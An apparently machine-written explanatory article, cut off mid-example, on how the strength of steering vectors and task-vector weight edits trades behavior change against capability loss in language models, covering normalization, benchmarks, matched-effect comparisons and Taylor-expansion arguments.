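# How the strength of a behavioral edit affects a language model's capabilities

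## What a behavioral edit is and how its strength is set

A behavioral edit is a change to a language model's internal numbers meant to alter how the model behaves, such as how cheerful it sounds or how readily it refuses a request, but not what it can do. Most such edits use a direction, which determines the kind of change, and a single number that multiplies the direction before it goes into the model. This number is the edit's strength, which papers also call the coefficient, the multiplier or the steering factor. A higher strength usually changes the behavior more, up to a point, but it also tends to reduce the model's knowledge, reasoning or fluency. Researchers measure this drop against the unedited model and call it capability loss. Anyone who makes an edit therefore has to choose a strength, and it is not obvious how to choose one.

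In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, toward joy at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. They had 190 people rate the texts for joy on a scale from 0 to 7. The average rating was 2.57 at strength 0, which leaves the model unchanged, rose to 4.63 at 0.30 and fell to 3.83 at 0.35. By 0.30, the edit had changed the content as well as the tone. Asked to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s, the unedited model wrote that the children went to school and the father to an office. At 0.30, the text mentions neither school nor office, and the family "heads out for a fun day".

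The results were worse for other emotions. When the team pushed texts toward disgust, readers' ratings of comprehensibility fell from 5.83 to 2.77 over the same range. Diallo and colleagues left out strengths above 0.35 because trial runs there often produced incoherent text.

A strength of 0.35 in one experiment is not necessarily weaker than the strengths of 8, 60 or 200 that other experiments use without trouble, mostly because the units differ. The units depend on what the number multiplies.

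### Two places to edit

A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and they are the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular prompt. The model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token it carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, through all of its layers. Every layer reads this list and adds something to it. The model chooses the next token based on the stream's final values, so, as *VIAS* (2026) notes, editing the stream changes what the model does.

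Weight edits usually begin with fine-tuning, that is, further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Write θ₀ for the weights before and θ₁ for the weights after. The difference τ = θ₁ − θ₀ is the task vector, a list of numbers as long as the list of weights itself. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) the edited model is the old one plus a multiple of that difference:

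θ = θ₀ + λτ

Here λ is the strength. At λ = 0 the original model is unchanged, and λ = 1 gives exactly the fine-tuned model. A value of 0.5 gives a model halfway between the two, a value of 2 moves the model twice as far as fine-tuning did, and a negative value moves it away from what fine-tuning taught it.

Full fine-tuning takes a lot of compute and memory, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. Since BA is already a difference from the original weights, λ scales it in the same way.

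The other place to edit is the activations. The common recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts with pairs of examples, one that shows the behavior and one that shows its opposite. The researcher runs the model on both, records the residual stream at some layer, and averages the differences. The result is a steering vector v. While the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the stream h:

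h ← h + αv

Here α is the strength. The weights don't change, and setting α to 0 switches the edit off. Diallo and colleagues built their joy vector in a similar way, by taking the average activation on joyful Reddit comments and subtracting the average on other kinds of comments. At a strength of 0.30, they added three tenths of that difference at every layer of the model.

### A steering vector is a change of bias

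These look like two separate techniques, and for some years researchers mostly studied them separately. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, fit them into one formula. Much of the arithmetic inside a layer consists of affine steps, in which the model multiplies an input h by a weight matrix W and then adds a constant vector b, the bias. An edited step looks like this:

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

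Subtract the unedited step, Wh + b, and what remains is the effect of the edit:

Δh = m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb

Each kind of edit fills in different parts of this expression. The last column below shows how many numbers each edit contains for an example layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and a LoRA of rank 16.

| Edit | Part of the step it changes | Change in the output | Numbers in the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
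| Fine-tuning one layer | W and b | m(ΔWh + Δb) | about 16.8 million |
| LoRA | W | mBAh | 131,072 |
| Steering vector | b | mΔb | 4,096 |

The last row is an exact identity. Adding αv to a step's output is the same as adding αv to its bias, or giving it a bias of αv if it had none. A true bias acts on every token, but experimenters often add their vector only from some point in the text onward, so it acts as a bias only on those later tokens. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, for instance, adds the vector from the start of the model's answer.

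Weight edits and steering vectors can be treated as one subject because they share this formula. Xu and colleagues also found that behavior and coherence respond to strength in similar ways across all three forms. At any strength, though, the edits differ in that the term ΔWh contains the input and the term Δb does not.

For example, a toy layer might take a single number h and output 2h + 1. Raising the weight from 2 to 2.5 raises the output by 2 when h is 4, lowers it by 2 when h is −4, and doesn't change it when h is 0. Raising the bias by 0.5 instead raises every output by 0.5. A weight edit can therefore have a large effect in one context and none in another. A fixed steering vector acts like the bias change, adding the same amount whatever the prompt.

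How far can one stand in for the other? Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, answer this with a Taylor expansion. Let s be the strength of a weight edit and h′(x, s) the residual stream that the edited model produces on input x. For small s,

h′(x, s) ≈ h(x) + s · ∂h′/∂s, with the derivative taken at s = 0.

The derivative is a steering vector that differs for each input. To get a single fixed vector, Kunda and colleagues average the derivative over a collection of sample activations, which gives the best fixed vector in the least-squares sense. Averaging introduces error because it discards the variation between inputs. The expansion also leaves a remainder, whose upper bound contains the square of the strength, so doubling the strength quadruples the bound, other things equal. Weight edits therefore correspond most closely to steering vectors when the strength is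 small, and a close match isn't guaranteed when it is large.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reach a similar first-order result in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, then examine what each kind of edit cannot express. A layer's output is x + F(x), where x is the stream's existing content, passed through unchanged, and F(x) is the layer's own contribution. Fine-tuning the layer can change F(x) but not x. Steering after the addition acts on the sum, so it cannot change either part separately. Their steering can depend on the stream, which makes it more flexible than a fixed vector. Training both together beat training either one alone by up to 3.8%. Weight edits and activation edits therefore overlap heavily but are not interchangeable.

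### Why the same number means different things in different models

How large an edit a given α makes depends on the model. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) measured the average norm of the residual stream, meaning its length as a vector, at the steered layer in each of four models. It was 9.4 in Llama-3.1-8B and 403.3 in Gemma-2-9B, a model of about the same size. The paper's steering vectors all have length 1, so α is the length of the vector added to the stream. An α of 8 is therefore 85% of the stream's average length in Llama and 2% in Gemma.

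The obvious remedy is to state strength as a fraction of the norm:

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

where ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and r is the average norm of the unedited stream at that layer. The next table does this for an edit that makes the model's reasoning longer or shorter. The third column gives the range of α within which Bhandari and Wade saw few or no outputs that ran on without end or came back empty, and the fourth divides that range by the norm.

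| Model | Average norm | Workable range of α | As a fraction of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 to +8 | −0.64 to +0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 10.4 | −4 to +4 | −0.38 to +0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | −40 to +40 | −0.15 to +0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | −200 to +200 | −0.50 to +0.50 |

The models' upper limits differ by a factor of fifty in raw units, but by a factor of less than six when expressed as fractions. Most of the gap in raw units therefore came from differences in scale, though a substantial gap remains.

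Suppose α = 4 works well in Llama and someone wants the equivalent strength in other models. The fraction is 4 / 9.4, or about 0.43. That gives an α of about 172 in Gemma, which is well within the workable range, but about 114 in Qwen, where outputs start failing at 60. Converting the units gives a much better first guess than copying the raw number, but it can still be badly wrong. Raj, who reports η next to every coefficient, also concludes that it does not remove the need to choose the strength separately for each model.

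*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that raw coefficients are nonetheless the convention, and that norms grow with model size. Results given as raw coefficients can be hard to interpret, even for the people who produced them. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) needed coefficients of 8 to 14 for a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 for a Gemma model. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the different lengths of the two models' feature vectors, but its steering formula divides each vector by its length before applying the coefficient, which should remove that difference. Much of the gap seems better explained by Gemma's residual stream being some forty times longer, as in Bhandari and Wade's measurements.

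Compression may also change what a given coefficient means. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports that storing a Qwen model's weights in a 4-bit format raised the norm from roughly 50 to roughly 430. The paper's coefficients of 40 to 60 are therefore 0.09 to 0.14 of the norm, and a coefficient of about 7 would reach the top of that range in the uncompressed model. Such a large increase is very unlikely to be general, though. Bhandari and Wade compressed three models to 8 bits and to the same 4-bit format, and the coefficient they needed for a given effect on sentiment stayed between 0.74 and 1.12 times the original. Adjusting for the norm barely changed that range, so the norms cannot have changed much.

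There is also a choice about whose norm to use. An average over many tokens is convenient, but tokens differ. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that norms cluster fairly tightly in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models and vary much more in Gemma, where one fixed addition will be a large fraction for some prompts and a small one for others. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, avoid the problem by scaling the addition to each token separately:

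h ← h + α‖h‖v̂

where v̂ is the steering vector cut to length 1. In this version α is itself the fraction, and they try values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model that handles images as well as text, questions the use of the norm as a unit of strength. The norms at its chosen layers run from 244 to 391, while the steering vectors, left at their natural length, measure only 33 to 59. One full norm would therefore be about seven times larger than any contrast in the data. This is a good reason not to start at η = 1, but a weaker objection to the unit itself, since one can start at η = 1/7. The comparison also shows that a steering vector's natural length carries information, because it is the distance between two kinds of text that the model really encounters. The strengths in the cheerfulness experiment are in units of that distance, which is a large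 part of why they look so small.

Even in a well-chosen unit, a strength describes the push at only one layer. Diallo and colleagues warn that the effect of a given strength depends heavily on how many layers receive the vector. They applied theirs to every layer at a strength of 0.30.

### Strength in merging and in training

Merging combines several fine-tuned models by adding their task vectors to the base model they share. In the notation of *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), with θ₀ again for the base weights, the merged model is

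θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

and each coefficient λ is the strength of one edit. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* uses a single λ for the whole sum and picks it by testing on held-out data.

When several task vectors are added with the same coefficient λ, the merged model's distance from the base also depends on how many vectors there are and the angles between them. If n task vectors each have length L and are at right angles to one another, their scaled sum has length λL√n. If they all point the same way, the length is λLn. At λ = 0.5, a single vector moves the model by 0.5L, while four vectors move it by L if they are at right angles and by 2L if they point the same way.

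Ordinary training has no multiplier λ, so strength refers to the amount of training, meaning the number and size of the steps, and to the distance ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖ that the weights have moved by the end. The size of the edit at λ = 1 therefore varies. Setting λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model that the task vector came from, and a long fine-tuning run may move the weights much further from the base model than a short one.

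The direction of an edit matters at least as much as its distance. Raj's steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same length barely raised it.

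## How capability loss is measured

The measured capability loss depends on the test as well as the edit. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two small open models toward personas such as "evil" and "humorous" and ran several tests as they increased the strength. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, scores fell by no more than 0.5% for all but one persona. They stayed that stable even at strengths where the models' ordinary writing had become incoherent, so running only MMLU would have missed the damage.

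### What the common tests can detect

The cheapest measure is perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and perplexity summarizes how well those probabilities predicted an actual text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ) )

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, and the quantity inside exp( ) is the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

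Perplexity depends on which model wrote the text and which model computes the probabilities. Izawa and colleagues had the edited model write the text and the unedited model compute the probabilities. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), a study of compressed models, calls this measure cross-perplexity and reports it alongside each model's perplexity on its own answers. A model's perplexity on its own answers can be low even when the text is bad, because a model stuck in a loop assigns high probability to the next repetition. Perplexity is also a poor test of knowledge, since a wrong name may change only one token in hundreds. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) cites a benchmark on which pruned models (models with some weights removed) lost much of their factual knowledge while their perplexity hardly rose.

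*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The test set has about 14,000 questions with four options each, according to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), so guessing scores 25%. Evaluators usually read the answer from the model's next-token scores, without having it generate text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, runs the model once on each question and compares its scores for A, B, C and D. This method is fast and repeatable, and it tests whether the model can recognize the right answer among the options.

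Math tests that require a worked solution are more demanding. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take several steps to solve. The model writes out a solution and a program checks the final number. MATH is a harder set with five levels of difficulty. Code tests are similar, but the tester runs the program the model wrote. *REAP the Experts* (2025) calls these tests generative and calls perplexity and multiple-choice tests discriminative.

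The measured loss depends heavily on how hard the test problems are. *VERS* (2026) steers a small reasoning model to double-check its work less. At one fixed steering strength, accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points on GSM8K, 3.05 on a 500-question sample of MATH and 7.0 on competition problems. Within the MATH sample, the loss was zero on the easiest problems (level 1) and 8.2 points on the hardest (level 5). Benchmark errors, which *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) puts at 5% of GSM8K, matter less here because they should lower the scores of the edited and unedited models about equally.

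The remaining option is to have another language model rate the output. Izawa and colleagues used a scale of 0 to 100 for coherence, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) used a scale of 0 to 2 for fluency. Such ratings can catch bad writing that the other tests miss, but they are hard to compare across papers. Izawa and colleagues' scale, for example, combines clarity, confusion and made-up facts in a single number.

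### Why long answers fail first

Suppose an answer takes t steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the answer. The chance of success is then pᵗ, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If an edit lowers p from 0.999 to 0.99, accuracy falls by less than one percentage point on a one-step question, but from 95% to 61% on a 50-step answer.

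The formula is a simplification because models sometimes correct themselves and p may not stay constant. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in earlier turns. The planted mistakes had little effect on models that reason at length before answering.

With steering, the damage may also build up as the model generates text. The usual method adds the vector at every new token, and each new token also depends on the model's stored record of earlier tokens, which were already steered. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, argue that small pushes can compound into a large one. When Xenos and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations with an ordinary steering vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on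 the intended concept fell from 36% to 10% as the model became repetitive.

Compounding isn't inevitable, though. *VERS* adds its vector only at paragraph breaks. When it reran 789 steered answers with and without the vector, the probabilities of 99.1% of the later tokens changed by less than a fifth. How often the vector is added probably matters a good deal.

Weight edits have the same weakness in long answers. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edits that insert a new fact into a model's weights. Many earlier evaluations supplied the correct preceding tokens at every step, so one mistake could not cause the next. When the model had to continue from its own tokens, one method's success fell from 0.94 to 0.80 and another's from 0.84 to 0.59.

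Multiple choice is also an easier test for reasons other than length. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, gave pruned models the same questions in both formats. Pruning removed 21% of the accuracy that could be lost when the model had to write the answer, but only 5% when it had to choose one. When a model could still choose the right answer but no longer write it, the answer's first token typically ranked third or fourth among all possible next tokens. That rank is often high enough to beat three wrong options, but the model writes the top-ranked token. Pruning is not a behavioral edit, so this result is stronger evidence about the test format than about steering.

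MMLU scores fall under steering when the model has to reason in writing before it answers. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi et al., 2026), accuracy fell from 64% to 46% in an 8B Llama model and from 86% to 73% in a 70B one. Some of the drop may be due to formatting, because the researchers counted answers without the required tag as wrong.

### One push or several hundred

Bhandari and Wade planned to use single-pass MMLU as their main measure of capability, but dropped it when they saw what it missed. They were studying whether compressing a model changes how much capability it loses when steered. They tested the four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whose norms differ so widely, each in its original 16-bit form and compressed to 8 and 4 bits. One steering vector made the text more positive, as rated by an automatic classifier, and another changed the length of the model's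 reasoning. They tested Gemma only with the length vector. They ran each combination five times, with fresh examples and a newly computed vector each time, for 105 runs in all.

They added the vector only at the last token of the text so far. Each token the model generates becomes the last one, so the vector is added about 200 times during a 200-token solution. For an MMLU question answered in a single pass, it is added once, immediately before the answer is read off. MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength they tried, but it fell from 0.80 to 0.36 when they steered all positions.

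Steering every position is also a much stronger edit than steering only the last token. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used coefficients up to 80 in a Llama model when it steered only the last prompt token or only the output, but no higher than 3 when it steered everything. Bhandari and Wade's comparison therefore proves that MMLU can detect damage from steering, but not how much damage the last-token edit did. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), which steered all tokens, found MMLU the most sensitive of its three benchmarks, with a loss of 16 points in one case. The flat MMLU result therefore comes from where the vector is added. A weight edit acts on every token and can affect MMLU scores, although a single forward pass still can't show mistakes building up.

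Some papers still rely on such tests. *MetaSteer* (2026) checks for side effects only with multiple-choice scoring and finds mostly small changes. This is weak evidence about tasks that require the model to write text.

Bhandari and Wade switched to GSM8K, with 200 problems per measurement and at most 512 tokens per solution. They counted unfinished or unreadable solutions as wrong. With 200 problems, the standard error of one measurement is about 2 percentage points for a model that scores 90% and 3.5 points for one that scores 55%, so a single measurement is weak evidence of a loss of a few points.

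### Comparing edits at matched effect

A better test doesn't help if the comparison is unfair. Two steering methods at α = 4 may change behavior by very different amounts, and the one that does less will often look safer. Bhandari and Wade instead choose a level of behavior change and find the strength α* at which each edit reaches it. The matched-effect cost is

cost = cap(0) − cap(α*)

where cap(α) is GSM8K accuracy at strength α. The following invented numbers show how the choice can reverse a ranking. "Positive" is the share of texts that a classifier rates as positive.

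| α | Method A: positive | Method A: accuracy | Method B: positive | Method B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 2 | 40% | 89% | 25% | 90% |
| 4 | 60% | 84% | 30% | 88% |
| 6 | 75% | 72% | 40% | 85% |

For a user who wants 40% positive texts, method A is the better choice. It reaches that target at α* = 2 and lowers the capability score by 1 point, while method B needs α* = 6 and lowers it by 5. Comparing the two methods at the same strength, α = 4, would favor B, because A lowers the score by 6 points there and B by only 2.

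Published comparisons often don't account for how strongly each method changes the behavior. Sprejer and colleagues found that steering reduced accuracy far more than asking for the behavior in the prompt, but it also scored higher on the behavior (3.34 against 2.98 on the 8B model). Some of the additional accuracy loss may have come from this stronger effect.

Matching also requires choosing which behavior to match, because two edits that affect one behavior equally may differ in their effect on another. *VERS* compared two directions at a strength where both removed about 90% of the paragraphs in which the model expressed doubt. One shortened the reasoning by 55% and the other by 27%. The accuracy losses, 4.7 and 2.7 points, were too uncertain to rank the two directions.

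For their own target level, Bhandari and Wade use a fraction f of the largest effect on the curve:

E* = E(0) + f · (E_max − E(0))

They start with f = 0.5. The uncompressed model sets the level, and its compressed versions must reach the same one.

### What the steering cost

On sentiment, the uncompressed models lost only 2 to 5 points on average, and compression made little difference. Pooled over three models, the loss from steering was 1.0 point smaller in 8-bit form than in 16-bit form, with a 90% interval from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 points larger. This interval lies within the 3-point margin that Bhandari and Wade set in advance for calling two losses equivalent. For the 4-bit form, the interval was too wide to tell whether the losses were equivalent.

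Compressing the Mistral model to 4 bits lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 0.545 to 0.365 before any steering. Steering then lowered the compressed model's accuracy by 8 points less than the original's, but this smaller drop doesn't show that compression helps, because the compressed model had less accuracy to lose.

Edits to answer length worked differently. Lengthening was gradual at first, with Qwen's median answer growing from 203 to 258 tokens as the edit strength α rose to 40. Above 40, answers began to run toward the 2,048-token limit, and at still higher strengths none finished properly. Shortening had almost no gradual range. Answers shrank by 12% to 30% at best, and past that the models abruptly returned empty answers.

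This collapse also broke the matching rule. When every answer at some strength failed, the software recorded a length of zero. In three of the four models, the rule then selected that zero as the largest effect, which put the supposed halfway point at the edge of the collapse. The average capability loss was 0.080 where fewer than 5% of answers near α* had failed, and 0.529 where at least 30% had. Most of the larger loss presumably came from broken output rather than longer reasoning.

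Bhandari and Wade corrected the rule by first discarding every strength at which more than 10% of answers failed. After this change, lengthening lowered the uncompressed models' accuracy by about 2 points or less. For Qwen and Gemma, however, the nearest accuracy readings were two to four steps away on the grid of strengths, so their figures are largely interpolated. There is no figure for shortening because every model collapsed before reaching even the lowest target level.

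They also found that their GSM8K scoring program had missed correct solutions that ended in a bare number. Fixing it changed 1,644 verdicts from wrong to right. An error like this can be mistaken for capability loss if steering changes how a model formats its answers.

The study is also unfinished. The preregistered plan called for twelve combinations (four models with three judged behaviors each), but the paper reports only three, all on sentiment. Bhandari and Wade therefore present the pooled results as descriptive.

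### Expensive runs that drop out

The way f is chosen may make the reported capability losses look lower than they would otherwise. If an uncompressed run has a loss of 0.10 or more at f = 0.5, Bhandari and Wade try f = 0.4 and then 0.3, and use the first level at which the loss is below 0.10. If none qualifies, they drop the run. They chose the threshold as a limit on where their instrument is reliable, but it also keeps any uncompressed loss of 0.10 or more out of the average. If five runs had losses of 2, 4, 6, 12 and 16 points, the mean would be 8, but dropping the last two would lower it to 4.

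On sentiment, all 15 uncompressed runs passed once the scoring was fixed, so none dropped out. However, a minority of the Llama and Mistral runs passed only at 0.4 or 0.3 of the available effect. In those runs, reaching half of the effect must have lowered capability by at least 10 points. The average loss of 2 to 5 points therefore understates the loss at half effect, because it includes losses measured at weaker effects.

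In the length experiments, only three of Mistral's five runs passed under the repaired rule, and Llama never had all five pass. The cap on capability loss also applies only to the uncompressed model, so a run can pass because its measured loss was low by chance, however large the loss in its compressed counterpart. Llama's capability loss from lengthening was 0.021 in 16-bit form and 0.231 in 8-bit form, with very large variation between runs. Selection could account for part of that gap, so the gap is poor evidence that compression caused the extra loss.

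### What a fair measurement must report

A paper should at least report where the edit acts, how much it changed the behavior, and how much capability the model lost at that strength, preferably as a curve over several strengths. It should also report the unedited score of the exact model version it tested. At least one test should require long written answers and be hard enough for a loss to show. When *VERS* transferred its vector to larger models, they lost less than one point on a problem set they already solved 98% to 99% of, but 3 to 6 points on competition problems.

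Papers should count unfinished, empty and unreadable answers separately, since a user would treat them differently from a wrong answer. They should also report how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, as *Prune, Don't Merge* does. If 18 of 200 answers turn wrong and 16 turn right, the score drops by only one percentage point, although 34 answers changed between right and wrong. Because both versions of the model answer the same questions, the uncertainty should be calculated from the differences on each question, as in *VERS*. If a rule excludes runs, the paper should report how many were excluded, their capability losses, and the average loss with those runs included.

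## Why a stronger edit costs more

For small edits, doubling the strength roughly doubles the change in a model's behavior but quadruples the damage to its capabilities. Training has tuned the model to predict text well, so almost any change makes its predictions slightly worse. But it hasn't been tuned to maximize, for example, cheerfulness, so a small edit can make it more cheerful roughly in proportion to the edit's strength. A short calculation makes this precise for weight edits, and a similar one works for steering vectors.

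### The cost of a small weight edit

Let L(θ) be the cross-entropy of a model with weights θ on a large sample of ordinary text. A lower L means better predictions. Adding λτ to the original weights θ₀ changes L by approximately

L(θ₀ + λτ) − L(θ₀) ≈ λ g·τ + (λ²/2) τᵀHτ

This is a second-order Taylor expansion, which is accurate when λτ is small. Each entry of the gradient g is the rate at which L rises as one weight increases, so g·τ is the slope of L in the direction of the edit. The Hessian H contains the second derivatives of L, which describe how each entry of g changes as the weights change. The product τᵀHτ is the curvature of L along the edit.

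Training lowers L until its slopes are close to zero. At a minimum, g is exactly zero, so the first term vanishes and the edit raises L in proportion to λ². The behavior is usually not at a maximum or minimum, so its expansion starts with a term proportional to λ, which dominates for small edits.

Suppose the behavioral gain is 10λ points and the capability loss is 2λ² points.

| Strength λ | Behavioral gain | Capability loss | Loss per point of gain |
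|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 0.4 |

If a loss of 2 points is acceptable, λ can go up to 1, for a gain of 10. Doubling the acceptable loss to 4 points only allows λ to rise to about 1.41, for a gain of 14. Because the loss depends on λ², subtracting a small edit causes about the same loss as adding it.

Some evidence suggests that the gain starts out close to linear. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares 14 steering directions using a formula in which the effect is proportional to the strength and to how well the direction lines up with the usual difference-of-averages vector. The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 or higher in all six cases, although they were consistently too low for Gemma. The comparison held side effects at one fixed level, so it tests the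 effect of direction more thoroughly than the effect of strength.

### Two edits of the same length can have very different costs

The curvature τᵀHτ depends on both the length and the direction of the edit. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) approximates it as

τᵀHτ ≈ ‖τ‖² · tr(H) / d

where d is the number of weights and tr(H), the sum of the diagonal entries of H, divided by d is the average curvature over all directions. Under this approximation, an edit twice as long costs four times as much. It assumes that τ does not line up with the steepest directions, and a lot depends on that. Take a toy model with 100 weights, a curvature of 100 in one direction and no curvature in the other 99. The average curvature is 1, so the approximation gives an edit of length 1 a cost of 0.5. The true cost is 50 if the edit points in the steep direction and zero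 if it points in one of the flat ones. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses this fact to insert new information into a model, by removing the parts of each update that point in sensitive directions.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of real models the same distance in different directions and compared the effects. A short move in a random direction had almost no effect. In the worst direction they could find, every score collapsed at the smallest distance they tried. Fine-tuning directions fell in between, depending on the training data. Moving the weights in the direction given by ten steps of training on harmful examples made the model's safety collapse quickly but left its math and coding scores intact.

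The same experiments show a limit of the λ² rule. Cross-entropy rose smoothly with distance, but scores on tests where the model writes an answer stayed flat for a while and then fell off a cliff. These are the coding scores of Qwen2.5-7B along a random direction, where a distance of 1 means random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on every weight:

| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
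|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

Going from 3 to 6 doubles the distance, but the loss grows elevenfold, from 0.08 to 0.88, instead of fourfold. One reason is that the model's answer changes only when a wrong token becomes more likely than the right one, so cross-entropy can rise over a range of strengths before any answer changes. Chen and colleagues think this is not the full explanation, because the wording of answers often changed within the flat region while the final result stayed correct. In either case, a benchmark can show no loss at one strength and a severe loss at twice that strength, even though the underlying damage grew steadily.

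### When a small weight edit helps

The first term of the expansion survives whenever the model is not at a minimum of the particular L that someone cares about. If g·τ is negative, a small edit lowers L, and the best strength is

λ* = −g·τ / τᵀHτ

provided the curvature is positive. For example, with g·τ = −4 and τᵀHτ = 8, the change in L is −4λ + 4λ². L is lowest at λ = 0.5, where it has fallen by 1. At λ = 1 the whole improvement is gone, and at λ = 2 the edit has raised L by 8.

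In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) derive this formula for a model that learns from one kind of text at a time, with λ restricted to the range 0 to 1. They trained a small GPT-2 model on ten kinds of text in turn, and after each stretch of training they kept a fraction λ of the change in the weights. With stretches of 512 batches, the model's average improvement over all ten kinds was 0.463 bits per token at λ = 0.6 and 0.386 at λ = 1, which keeps the whole change. With stretches of a single batch, λ = 1 worked best.

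This fits the formula, since long training produces a large edit that overshoots the best point and short training does not. In a test on books, scaling the edit down likewise helped at the three higher learning rates, where each edit was larger, and hurt at the lowest one. However, the averages include the kind of text the model had just trained on, so they show that a partial edit can beat a full one, but not that a behavioral edit improves unrelated abilities.

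A model can also be at a minimum of the average loss on text without being at a minimum for each task. If moving the weights in some direction lowers the loss on one task and raises it on another at the same rate, the average slope is zero, but each task's loss still has a first-order term. Gan and Isola (2026) argue in *Neural Thickets* that large models are in roughly this position. They added small random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models and found that many of the altered models scored higher than the original on a given task, and that the share that did so grew with model size. When they tested 500 random changes on seven tasks, the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others.

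This finding is probably weaker than it looks. Anyone who tries hundreds of random changes will find some that score well by luck. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a stricter check on GSM8K that retested the best 20 of 300 random changes on new questions. On average, only a fifth of the 20 still beat the original model, and in 6 of 18 models none did. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) added random numbers to the model's output scores instead of changing its weights. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as changing all the weights. They conclude that the gains can come from trying many variants, selecting the best and letting them vote. Chen and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score stayed at 0.84 at the noise level Gan and Isola used to count improvements.

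Still, the basic point holds, because fine-tuning could not improve a model's score on a task if the model were already at its best on that task. Chen and colleagues add that a random direction in a space with billions of dimensions is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to g, so the first term is close to zero for random noise even where g is not. A task vector comes from training, so it need not be nearly perpendicular to g, and its first term can be substantial and either positive or negative.

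### A simplified model of steering

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes how a steering vector changes a model's next-token probabilities as the strength α grows. An exact answer is too hard to derive for a real transformer, so the paper begins with a much simpler model.

In this model, the vocabulary splits into concepts that do not overlap, such as joyful words and gloomy words. Each context (the text so far) contains words from a single concept, but the next word may come from another. A word has one probability after any context of its own concept and a lower one after any other context. The model has no layers. It stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every word. Training is assumed to be perfect, so the model's probabilities exactly match those in the training data.

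Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of words. In return, the effect of steering becomes very simple. The steering vector v is again a difference of averages, here between contexts of the target concept and an equal number of other contexts. Adding αv to h gives each word z the new probability

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

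where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. M(z), which they call the log-odds, is the average of log p(z) over the target contexts minus its average over the other contexts. It is positive for words of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. Steering therefore multiplies each word's probability by its own factor and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Here is an invented case with four words. After a joyful context the probabilities are 40% for "glad", 50% for "joyful", 8% for "tired" and 2% for "gloomy". After a sad context they are 4%, 1%, 55% and 40%. The log-odds are then log(40/4) = 2.30 for "glad", 3.91 for "joyful", −1.93 for "tired" and −3.00 for "gloomy". Steering a sad context toward joy gives these probabilities:

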